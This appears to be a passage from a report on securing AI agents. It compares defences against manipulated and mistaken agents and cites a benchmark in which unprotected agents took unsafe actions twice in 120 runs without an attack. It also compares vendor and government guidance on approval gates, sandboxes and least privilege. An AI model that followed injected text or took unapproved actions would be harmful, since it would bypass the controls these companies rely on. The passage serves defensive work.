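Most of these tests involve attackers, but a company also needs protection when its agent misunderstands a harmless request.

| Measure | Against a manipulated agent | Against a mistaken agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training to rank instructions | Makes attacks harder | Little help |
| Input classifiers | Stop some attacks | No help |
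| Ban on the full trifecta | Prevents data theft | Prevents some accidental leaks |
| CaMeL | Stops outside text from adding actions | Limited help, because a bad plan still runs |
| Narrow, short-lived permissions | Limit the damage | Limit the damage |
| Sandbox and limits on outgoing traffic | Limit the damage | Limit the damage |
| Gate that checks trusted records | Blocks unapproved actions | Blocks unapproved actions |
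| Human approval | Catches what the reviewer can recognise | Catches what the reviewer can recognise |

Measures that examine or limit an agent's actions work whatever its reason for taking them, whereas measures that look for attacks can't prevent harm when there is no attack. At PocketOS, for example, a classifier looking for attacks would have found nothing suspicious.

*NetInjectBench* includes a small, direct test of whether a gate built against attackers also stops ordinary errors. In 120 runs without an attack, the unprotected agents took an unsafe action twice, and with the gate they took none. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the gate can stop such errors. It would not stop an agent from making an approved change when a sensible engineer would have waited.

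### What the guidance asks of customers

Both industry and government advise companies not to rely on the model alone. OpenAI calls instructions a weak defence and advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, for example by setting a payment limit in the payment system itself. The Frontier Model Forum recommends limits that text in the agent's context cannot override, supplemented by classifiers. The six national cyber agencies want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

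The three sources differ on how much access an agent should keep after it reads something from a stranger. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre passes on the strictest design rule, which would reduce the agent's privileges to the stranger's level. OpenAI would let the agent continue, with an independent check before it sends money, changes records or contacts customers. The Forum leaves the balance between security and usefulness to the company. For an invoice agent, OpenAI's version is the most practical because the agent could still prepare a draft, but it also depends most on the quality of the check.

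Much of the work of securing agents falls to the customer. The Forum asks model developers to keep improving their defences against prompt injection and corrupted memory. It assigns sandboxes, least privilege, monitoring and, where appropriate, audit logs to the companies that deploy agents. OpenAI's checklist for security managers includes an inventory of every agent, tests with planted instructions and a way to stop an agent and revoke its access. Both organizations have an interest in this division, because the Forum represents model developers and OpenAI is one. The division is also practical, because only the customer knows which payments it has approved.

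The measures that held up best in these tests are mostly ones the customer has to set up. A small firm like the simulated asset manager probably cannot employ people to maintain approval records and test its sandboxes, as a bank can. Vendors could take on more of this work through safer default settings, such as Railway's delay on deletions and Microsoft's block on new suppliers.
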